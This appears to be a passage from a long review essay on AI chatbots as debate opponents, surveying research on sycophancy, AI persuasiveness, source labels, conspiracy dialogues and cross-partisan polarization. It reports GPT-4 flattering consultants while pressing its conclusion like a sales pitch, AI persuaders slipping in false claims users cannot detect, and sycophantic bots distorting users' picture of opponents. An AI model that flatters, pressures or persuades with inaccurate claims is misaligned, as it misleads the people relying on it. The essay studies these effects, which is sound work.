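Some models have the opposite fault and keep defending a conclusion when users challenge it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics. When the consultants pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After that it tried a wider range of appeals, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch.

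GPT-4 was both flattering and unyielding, so an apologetic tone is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. The consultants often asked for reasons or clarification, so GPT-4 may have had no rival answer to agree with. They also chose when to push, and those with the worst recommendations had the most reason to continue, so the study can't show that pressure alone caused the escalation. GPT-4 sometimes held firm when it was wrong, which is as unhelpful to someone testing an idea as giving in when it was right.

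A good opponent should change its position when given a good argument. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how far arguments move a model when the user expresses no opinion. They asked nine models neutral questions about 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, from gun control to fighting in hockey. The prompts contained either no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides.

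The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time it saw only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it saw only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could also sharply change a model's verdicts. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, every time it saw only criticisms, but only 6.7% of the time when one favourable argument was added.

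The models were easier to persuade on some issues than on others. In 38.6% of combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments, and on some issues even one-sided arguments did not change its answer. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found similar limits with five models and 30 questions. One-sided arguments often persuaded the models, though most answers did not change to agreement. Arguments taken from unrelated questions were less effective, so the models were responding to the content and not merely to the presence of a one-sided case.

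This creates a problem in long conversations even for a model that never flatters anyone. The woman supplies most of the arguments for her own side, and they pile up in the text the model reads before each reply. If the model gives short answers when it plays her opponent, nearly all of that text could be hers. She can restore the balance by pasting in an article by a real opponent. The Affordable Care Act example suggests that even one good argument might be enough to do this, although current models may react less strongly to a single argument than those of 2025 did.

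### Listening without conceding

An opponent can hold its ground without being rude. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a speaker is willing to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker hedges claims, points out areas of agreement, acknowledges the other person's perspective and phrases things positively. Isley and colleagues distinguish receptiveness from deference, in which the user's view changes the model's judgment.

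Suppose the woman tells the hospice doctor that safeguards will prevent abuse. A deferential doctor might reply:

> That's a fair point. With proper safeguards in place, I think my worry about pressure on patients is mostly answered.

A receptive one might say:

> I can see why safeguards reassure you, and if this becomes law I'd want them too. But two doctors' signatures don't show whether a patient thinks she is a burden to her daughter. Which safeguard would catch that?

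Both replies are courteous and begin by granting her something. Only the second leaves her with a question to answer.

Tests that look for a flattering tone may confuse receptiveness with flattery. To measure receptiveness, Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score features such as hedging and acknowledgment, and weighted them using human ratings of 2,860 texts. These scores are a rough guide, since they correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings. Among replies that told the Reddit posters they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones also scored higher on the usual signs of flattery, with a correlation of 0.64. When the researchers had a model rewrite people's blunt replies more receptively, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the signs of flattery increased. Readers in the experiment preferred the receptive versions. Training a model to avoid signs of flattery might make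 it harsher without making it any more independent.

However, simply asking for a receptive manner also made the models more deferential. Claude Sonnet 5's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Isley and colleagues avoided most of this increase by having the model write its answer first and then revise the wording while keeping the judgment. Both models still became much more receptive, and their deference scores were 0.48 and 0.50, respectively.

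A user can copy this method by asking the hospice doctor to first write her strongest objection to the latest argument, then reword it kindly. Isley and colleagues tested only single pieces of moral advice, so it is not known whether the doctor would still object after the fifth reply.

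## Are people more open to disagreement from an AI than from a person?

If the hospice doctor's objection to assisted dying is a good one, the woman might take it more seriously from a chatbot, which has no career or faith to defend. She might also dismiss it because no person vouches for it. To test how the source affects people's reactions, researchers show everyone the same words and change only what they say about the source. In other experiments, they hide the source and let AI models and people argue in their own words. Those experiments measure who argues more persuasively, so an AI could be more persuasive even if people were no more open to disagreement from an AI.

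### The same message under two labels

In four preregistered experiments, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek showed 2,061 people messages that argued against their beliefs. In one example, a supporter of vaccines read a case against vaccination (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). The researchers prepared the messages themselves, then told some readers that people had written them and others that an AI had.

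In the first two experiments, readers were more receptive to the opposing case when they believed it came from an AI. In the third, they were more willing to share it and to look for more information about it. In the fourth, they felt less animosity towards the other side. Readers also rated the AI as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them, and the researchers think these perceptions explain its advantage. Tormala told Walsh that people tend to assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, so they stop listening.

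People can be receptive to an argument without being persuaded by it. The woman could read the doctor's objection with interest, send it to a friend and still support the law as much as before. She would have gained something, because she wanted to know whether she was missing anything. Lu and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that the AI label also changed people's opinions or reduced their animosity.

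Other researchers have measured opinion change directly and found no advantage for AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and did not mention an author to the rest. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose about one point more with the human label than with the AI label, with a margin of error from 2.9 points in favour of the human label to 0.8 in favour of the AI label.

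That result is compatible with Lu's. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues that do not divide people much, so readers had little reason to distrust a human author. They also described both the human and the AI author as experts, which may have mattered more than whether the author was human. Their data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

People may also be less keen on AI when they choose what to read. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025), Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues asked 2,011 Americans to evaluate news stories with randomly varied features, including the source. Participants trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from the other political side, and were just as reluctant to read it. They strongly preferred sources that shared their politics. Lu's participants, by contrast, already had the opposing message in front of them.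 An AI label might therefore help an opposing argument get a fair reading once people see it, but not lead them to seek it out.

A human opponent may not be at much of a disadvantage compared with an AI. In an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* found that people became more open to other views when a counterargument used evidence instead of emotion, and when its tone was respectful. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or the opposing one.

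### When the "expert" is a chatbot

The best tests of AI and human labels in conversation are about conspiracy theories. Participants describe a theory they believe, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI that argues against it, and then rate their confidence again.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* with 955 people who believed either a conspiracy theory or something else that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor a more human tone made a detectable difference.

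The word "expert" does not have to mean a person, and 21% of participants in the expert group suspected their partner was an AI. Another 45% later clearly indicated in writing that they thought their partner was human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that this does not mean "source effects never matter", only that they did not limit persuasion in this setting.

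In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that the AI label made a chatbot less persuasive on a more personal subject, the reverse of what they expected. They recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds. The researchers introduced it to one group as an AI and to another as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points in the AI group and 13 in the "human" group.

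Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed person, and as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image. Lu's readers thought the opposite. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially when the subject is their health. Some earlier health research is consistent with this. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

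The size of Ballot's gap is doubtful, however. The researchers removed 87 people, nearly a third of the human group, who suspected that their partner was not human. Similarly sceptical people stayed in the AI group because that group was not deceived. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the human group's average fall to about 9 points. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the gap could depend on who stayed in the study.

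Lu's experiments remain the best evidence that people are more willing to listen to disagreement when it comes from an AI. Some of the experiments on opinion change found no difference between AI and humans, and others found that humans were more persuasive, so the woman should not expect a chatbot to change her mind more easily than a person would.

### Why the dialogues work, and why some people reject them

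If the label isn't doing the work, something else about these conversations must be. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for it by changing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 American believers in a conspiracy theory argued with GPT-4:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
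| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did little. In a second experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

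These results are encouraging for someone who sets up an AI opponent, because she knows it will argue against her. Lu's readers were more receptive partly because they thought the AI had less intention of persuading them, but in this experiment, people who knew it was trying to persuade them still changed their minds. The experiment could only reliably detect differences of 6 or 7 points, though, so the warning may have reduced persuasion by a smaller amount.

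People who trusted AI more were persuaded slightly more. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that belief fell about 2 points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But the conversations still lowered belief by almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

Many participants were not persuaded at all. The researchers asked people whose belief had stayed the same or grown stronger to explain why, and 474 gave usable answers. Some said the AI's arguments were shallow or lacked evidence, and others said the AI was untrustworthy or biased. People who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak also changed their minds less, but having heard many counterarguments made little difference. This suggests that a user who asks an AI for the best case against her view and rejects it isn't necessarily closed-minded, because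 the case may have been weak.

It is unclear how far this applies to the woman's question about assisted dying. Evidence can refute the factual claims in a theory about the moon landing. Assisted dying also involves factual questions, such as how often safeguards fail, but evidence cannot settle whether a patient has the right to choose death.

### A warning that the AI is on the other side

Lu and colleagues inferred from readers' ratings that an AI benefits from seeming unbiased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this more directly by making an AI seem biased. In a preregistered experiment, GPT-4.1 had a three-round conversation with each of 2,144 Americans and tried to change their mind. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of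 affordable housing.

Before the conversation, some participants read nothing about bias, and some read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read that it leaned liberal and Democrats that it leaned conservative. The strongest warning added true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, including his political donations and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

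Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest one.

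People who read the strongest warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. That could help someone who wants to test her opinion, because accepting an opponent's every claim does little to test it. But the warned participants were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

About three-quarters of the effect remained after the strongest warning, so perceived neutrality accounts for only part of an AI's persuasiveness, and that part may be easy to lose. Politicians in both American parties already accuse chatbots of bias, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans who had read no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was against them. A user can also remove the appearance of neutrality by asking the model to play a committed member of the other party. Users might then be as unreceptive to the persona as to a human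 partisan, but these experiments did not test that.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

An AI could still be the more persuasive opponent if it argues better. Robb Willer and colleagues, whose work Walsh also describes, found that short AI-written messages were about as persuasive as human ones when readers did not know who wrote them. In live conversation, the AI is much more persuasive than a person.

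Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants with an AI or a human persuader to discuss one of ten British policy questions by text, without telling them which they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100 more than a chat about a non-political subject. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2.

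Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain could be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

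The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where shorter replies worked as well as long ones. But those shorter replies made only a third fewer claims, and the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in effectiveness. One well-chosen fact may also be enough to undermine a conspiracy theory, whereas each side of a policy question has many reasons to list.

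The AI also changed behaviour more than human persuaders did, at least when little was at stake. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly faded. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

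If an AI opponent changes the woman's mind, she should be careful about what she concludes, because the same system could probably have persuaded someone else of the opposite view by producing more claims than that person had time to answer. She can reduce this advantage by asking for one short objection at a time.

### More claims and more mistakes

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their study's conversations and found that participants mostly could not spot the false ones, which makes a large number of claims more harmful. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

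An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that where post-training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive.

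Information seems to drive both changes. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of checkable claims accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasion between models. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) adds that arguments tended to become less accurate as they included more information. Models pushed to supply more facts may start including false ones.

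The trade-off is a tendency that a developer may be able to avoid. In the contest with human persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate. Accuracy can also depend on which side a model argues for. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which models made more false statements when supporting right-wing candidates than left-wing ones. A left-wing user who asks for a right-wing opponent might therefore get less accurate arguments than a right-wing user who asks for a left-wing opponent.

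Greater openness to an AI is therefore a benefit only when its case is accurate. Tormala made a similar point to Walsh, saying that his team's research was "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate". If the woman is suspicious of a human campaigner, she may ignore a sound argument about pressure on patients, but her suspicion also protects her from an invented statistic about abuse. If she is more receptive to the chatbot because it seems informed and impartial, she is more likely to accept both.

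If one in ten of an AI assistant's claims were false, a conversation with 37 claims would contain three or four false ones, and the user would probably not notice them. She might give up a well-founded opinion because of them, or prepare an answer to a figure that no real opponent uses.

A faithful portrayal makes this harder because it includes mistakes like the neighbour's about the cost of prison. Most people would be cautious about that claim if the neighbour made it, but they may accept it from a chatbot, even one that is only playing him. The user therefore needs to know which statements the model is making only in character and which it would also make outside the role. She could ask it afterwards to drop the role and list the factual claims it made, with a source for each that she can check.

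## What changes in people after they talk with an AI opponent?

Suppose the chatbot, playing a hospice doctor, gets its facts right and the woman still supports assisted dying afterwards. The conversation may still have helped her understand more accurately what opponents believe, feel warmer towards them, or become more willing to talk to a real one. Researchers measure these three outcomes separately from opinion on the issue, because a conversation can change one without changing the others.

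Much of the evidence comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. "Synthetic contact" means a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other party. The name refers to an idea in social psychology, which Gordon Allport set out in 1954, that prejudice falls when members of different groups meet under good conditions. Such contact is difficult in politics because people avoid meeting the other side.

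### Getting people to talk at all

The first study measured how much people would put up with to avoid talking with a political opponent. Its 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute text conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of writing about their own death. The researchers changed the length of the writing task between choices until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Half expected to talk with a live person and half with an AI. All participants had to do whichever task they chose last, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

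On average, participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, and three minutes with an AI opponent as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes of it. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant found the AI only slightly easier to face. Most of the gap between the averages comes from a minority who strongly wanted to avoid a human opponent, and they are the people for whom a chatbot makes the most difference.

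Of the five studies, only this one compared an AI with a human partner, and it compared how much people wanted to avoid the conversation, not what they got out of it. Some participants later talked with a real opponent. The researchers found no insults in those conversations, and in one, a Republican and a Democrat each admitted to disagreeing with their own party about immigration. The researchers did not report whether these conversations changed anyone's beliefs or feelings, so the synthetic contact studies cannot show that a chatbot does as well as a person.

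### Learning what the other side believes

The second study tested how accurately people could guess the other party's views. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans how far they agreed with six statements about the environment, such as one about accepting some inconvenience to act in a greener way. Participants also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer as a member of that party. Participants asked it about environmental policy for ten minutes, then guessed again.

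The Democrats' guesses about Republicans missed the true average by 1.68 points on a five-point scale before the conversation and by 1.05 points afterwards. The Republicans' guesses missed by 0.70 points and then by 0.54. Both groups improved, although the bots gave a distorted picture. When the researchers put the six statements to the bots, the Republican bot scored 0.61 standard deviations below real Republicans, and the Democratic bot scored 0.56 above real Democrats:

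| Average agreement with the six statements (1 to 5) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| What members of the party said | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| What the other party guessed beforehand | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| What the bot said | 3.08 | 4.58 |

The two bots were about three and a half times as far apart as the two parties, an exaggeration similar to the one Bang and colleagues found in simulated survey answers. Democrats could still learn something from the Republican bot because they had started with an even more exaggerated view of Republicans. The average Democrat thought Republicans were against green products, when in fact they were moderately in favour.

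The Democratic bot was a better guide than the typical Republican's guess. It missed by 0.43 points, while individual Republicans missed by 0.70 on average. The average of the Republicans' guesses was closer to the truth than the bot was, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out.

A little arithmetic shows when such a bot would mislead. If a user moves a fraction w of the way towards the bot's answer,

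new guess = old guess + w × (bot's answer − old guess)

A Democrat who guessed 2.16 for Republicans and moved halfway towards the bot's 3.08 would end up at 2.62, reducing the error from 1.57 points to 1.11. Another Democrat, who has Republican relatives, might guess 3.60, which is only 0.13 points off. Moving halfway towards the same bot would lower that guess to 3.34 and triple the error to 0.39. A Republican who guessed 3.96 for Democrats would get closer to the truth by moving halfway towards the Democratic bot's answer, but would end up further away than the original guess by accepting that answer completely.

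An exaggerated opponent therefore helps people who know very little about the other side and harms people who know it fairly well. The woman has no friends who oppose assisted dying, so she may well be in the first group, but she can't check whether she is. The more she relies on the chatbot, the more her picture of opponents will resemble the chatbot's portrayal of them.

The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the other findings because this study had no control group. People who answer the same questions twice may do better the second time just from having thought about them. Some evidence suggests that the conversations themselves helped, since Democrats improved more when the bot's remarks were closer to the content of the six statements, but Republicans showed no such pattern.

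A bot that agrees too much can mislead users in the other direction. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans each chose a political issue, stated their view and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the bot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. Among participants whose bot agreed with them, those given a bot from the other party afterwards placed that party 11.3 points closer to their own position, on a 100-point scale, than those given a bot from their own party.

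The participants may have felt that they had learned something about the other party. But the bot agreed with them only because the researchers had assigned it that role, so its agreement was not evidence of what the party's members think. Partisans often exaggerate how much they disagree, so some participants will have ended up closer to the truth by luck, but the study did not measure accuracy. Sycophancy could create the same impression without any instruction from researchers. If the hospice doctor keeps conceding, the woman may conclude that opponents of assisted dying mostly agree with her.

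### Warmth, and how long it lasts

In the second study, ratings of the other party on the feeling thermometer rose by 4.3 degrees after the conversation. Slightly under half of the participants became warmer, and most of the others did not change. The third study added the control groups that the second lacked. It assigned 679 Democrats to spend ten minutes questioning a Republican bot about environmental policy, arguing with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had questioned the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with 17.0 in the cats-or-dogs group and 17.1 in the Space Invaders group, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations from either control. Chatting with a friendly bot was therefore not enough to make participants warmer towards Republicans.

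The third study also has a weakness. After the researchers excluded people for reasons such as switching browser tabs too often, 198 remained in the Republican-bot group, compared with 244 and 237 in the others. If the groups began at equal size, the Republican-bot group lost many more people, and those who disliked Republicans most may have been the most likely to get distracted. Participants hadn't rated Republicans beforehand, so there is no way to check. In the fifth study, they did. 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either a Republican bot or the cats-and-dogs bot, and the Republican bot raised their warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 degrees more than the other bot did.

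A week later, 924 of them rated Republicans again. The difference had shrunk to 1.03 degrees, with a margin of error from −0.4 to 2.5. When this follow-up was combined with one from the third study, for a total of 1,467 people, a small effect remained (d = 0.12). It was larger (d = 0.26) among the more committed half of partisans. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and in the fifth study alone the difference between more and less committed partisans could have been due to chance. They suggest that repeated conversations might build lasting warmth, since a bot is always available, but they did not test this. Repeated conversations would also expose the user to more of whatever the bot exaggerates.

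### The same conversation with a real opponent

Warmth toward the other party also fades after conversations with people. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans who were strangers for video calls that typically lasted 12 to 18 minutes. In their first experiment, 478 people described their idea of a perfect day, and some learned just before the call that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew rated the other party's voters nine degrees warmer than those who did not. Three months later, the difference had disappeared.

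The second experiment, with 338 people, repeated the perfect-day conversation and added two political ones. In one, partners explained what they liked about their own party, and in the other, they explained what they disliked about their partner's party. The perfect-day conversation again produced warmth (d = 0.41). Neither political conversation had a clear effect, and partners who praised their own parties felt much less listened to. Each group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the two political conversations combined clearly did worse than the perfect-day one.

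Evidence from outside the United States is similar. An online experiment, *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, found that conversations across party lines reduced polarization less when the partners disagreed.

The synthetic contact researchers note that talking about politics with an AI opponent made people warmer toward the other side, while talking with a human opponent did not. They suggest this may be because people don't fear a chatbot's judgment. That may be right, but the participants also had different tasks. Santoro and Broockman's participants spoke up for their own party or criticised the other, whereas those in the synthetic contact studies were told to find out how the other side thinks. Asking questions may create warmth regardless of whether a person or an AI answers them.

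Kim, Seckin and colleagues' experiment is a closer match, because its participants stated their own view and the bot replied to it. A bot from the other party that disagreed raised warmth by only 2.3 degrees compared with an agreeable bot from the participant's own party. Even this gain disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly noticed which side the bot took. When people argue with an AI instead of questioning it, the result looks much more like an argument between two humans. None of these experiments asked people to interview human opponents in the same way, which would be needed to find out whether the partner or the task matters more.

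If questioning is what helps, the woman would do better to ask the hospice doctor first what she has seen and what she fears, and save her own arguments for later. That might give her less of the challenge she came for, at least for the first few minutes.

### Arguing against someone while listening to them

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested how much an AI opponent's manner of arguing matters in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on four issues, including gun regulation and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini then argued against their most extreme view. One version of the bot was blunt. Another was receptive, hedging its claims and acknowledging the participant's points. A third was receptive and also listened actively, which mainly meant ending each message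 with a question. A control group chatted with a bot about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking with an AI.

People's opinions became less extreme after they argued with a bot, and the bot's manner made no detectable difference. Compared with the firefighters group, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt bot and 0.27 for the listening one.

How warmly people felt towards those who disagreed with them depended heavily on the bot's manner. On the feeling thermometer, people who talked with the listening bot were 0.23 standard deviations warmer than those who had the firefighters conversation, and 0.55 warmer than those who talked with the blunt bot. The blunt bot softened people's opinions but left them colder towards those who held the opposite one. Receptive language without the questions, tested only in the first experiment, avoided that harm but made people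 no warmer than the firefighters conversation did.

This seems to conflict with the synthetic contact studies, whose researchers concluded that information mattered more than friendliness, but their comparison of the two was uneven. They had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, score 4,012 conversations. The bots that represented a party differed most from the cats-and-dogs bot in how far they contradicted stereotypes of a group, with average scores of 2.83 and 1.33 out of 5. The scoring instructions gave the lowest mark on this measure to any conversation that was not about a social group, so a chat about cats could hardly have scored well.

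The third study provides better evidence, because its bot was given little instruction beyond its party and a request to talk like a normal person. The Republican bot was no friendlier than the cats-and-dogs bot and slightly less empathetic, yet it produced much more warmth. What a bot says can therefore matter even when its manner is ordinary. Hruschka and Appel showed that manner matters too, at least when the bot is trying to prove the user wrong. People who want to learn about an opponent's life and views need less reassurance than people who are under attack.

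This is another reason for the hospice doctor to use the receptive style that Isley and colleagues separated from giving in. A brusque doctor could change the woman's opinion just as much, but might leave her thinking that opponents of assisted dying are unpleasant people.

### Which side should the user take?

The woman could also swap roles, arguing against assisted dying while the chatbot defends it. Gamba and colleagues found that people who argued the opposite side, in an essay or against another student, moved towards that view. The exercise seems to work less well with an AI partner.

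In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues assigned 469 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting, while GPT-5.1 argued the other side. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone, again for or against their own view. Before and after the task, participants rated people who agreed with them and people who disagreed.

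People who argued for their own view while the AI opposed them moved further towards the other side's opinion (d = 0.20), and the gap between their feelings about those who agreed with them and those who disagreed shrank more (d = 0.21). Their opinions also shifted clearly more than those of people who wrote an essay for their own side (d = 0.43). Their feelings improved more than the essay writers' did too, but that difference (d = 0.33) fell just short of statistical significance.

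When people argued against their own view, having an AI partner made them report less understanding of the other side's perspective than writing the same kind of essay alone (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot defend what they really believed discouraged these participants from reconsidering it. That is plausible, because the chatbot gave them the best arguments for the opinion they already had. About 17% of them also failed to argue the side they were assigned.

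Two weeks later, those who had argued the opposite side scored a little higher on a general questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues compare this to a sleeper effect, in which an argument gains influence once people have forgotten their reasons for resisting it. They rightly call the finding exploratory, since it was one of many comparisons, a third of the participants had dropped out, and only ten people remained in the matching essay group. These questionnaires also record only how well people feel they understand others, which the experiments by Eyal and colleagues showed can be a poor guide to how well they actually do.

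In this experiment, the chatbot's manner made no clear difference to people who argued their own side, but for people who argued the opposite side, a collaborative discussion improved their feelings more than a debate did (d = 0.26). The first result seems at odds with Hruschka and Appel's. However, even Zhu's adversarial bot finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, so it was probably not as cold as Hruschka and Appel's blunt bot.

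On this evidence, the woman should let the chatbot oppose her. If she wants to try making the case against assisted dying, she should probably finish writing it herself before showing it to the chatbot.

### From the chatbot to a person

An AI opponent would be most useful if it led people to talk with real opponents, who can correct whatever it got wrong. The fourth synthetic contact study tested this with 1,069 Democrats and Republicans. They spent five minutes either discussing immigration with a bot playing a member of the other party or talking with the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes, and they had to do what they chose.

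Of the people who had talked with the political bot, 67% chose the real opponent, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The increase was clear among Republicans and could have been chance among Democrats, but its size did not differ reliably between the parties.

Six more people in every hundred is a modest gain, but it reflects what people did, not just an attitude they reported. However, the alternative was deliberately unpleasant, and outside an experiment people can avoid an opponent without accepting something unpleasant instead. The bot was also unusually pleasant to talk to. In this study and the fifth, the researchers instructed it to be warm and self-deprecating, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other person's view, and to admit where its own party was wrong. Participants may then have expected a real Republican or Democrat to behave the same way. The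 researchers reported only what people chose, not how the conversations with real opponents went, so it is unknown whether anyone was disappointed.

Other measures of readiness are harder to interpret. In Hruschka and Appel's study, participants who talked with the listening bot said they were more willing to talk with a person who disagreed with them than those who talked with the blunt bot (d = 0.29). Hruschka and Appel did not compare either group with the firefighters group on this measure, so the listening bot may have encouraged people or the blunt bot may have discouraged them. Participants also used more receptive language with a receptive bot, but when they later wrote a reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than other participants.

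Kim, Seckin and colleagues found that participants were less willing to talk about politics after a conversation with a disagreeing bot from the other party, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Much of that drop may come from the question, which asked about the group the bot represented. These participants were asked about the other party, while the comparison group was asked about its own. Among participants who had talked with a bot from the other party, willingness was only about 0.2 points lower when the bot had disagreed. In Santoro and Broockman's study, even a pleasant video call with a real opponent did not make participants more open to discussing politics with the other side.

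Only one of these experiments looked closely at how people behave when they talk with another person after practising with a chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot always opposed the student, always agreed, or gave an argument on each side.

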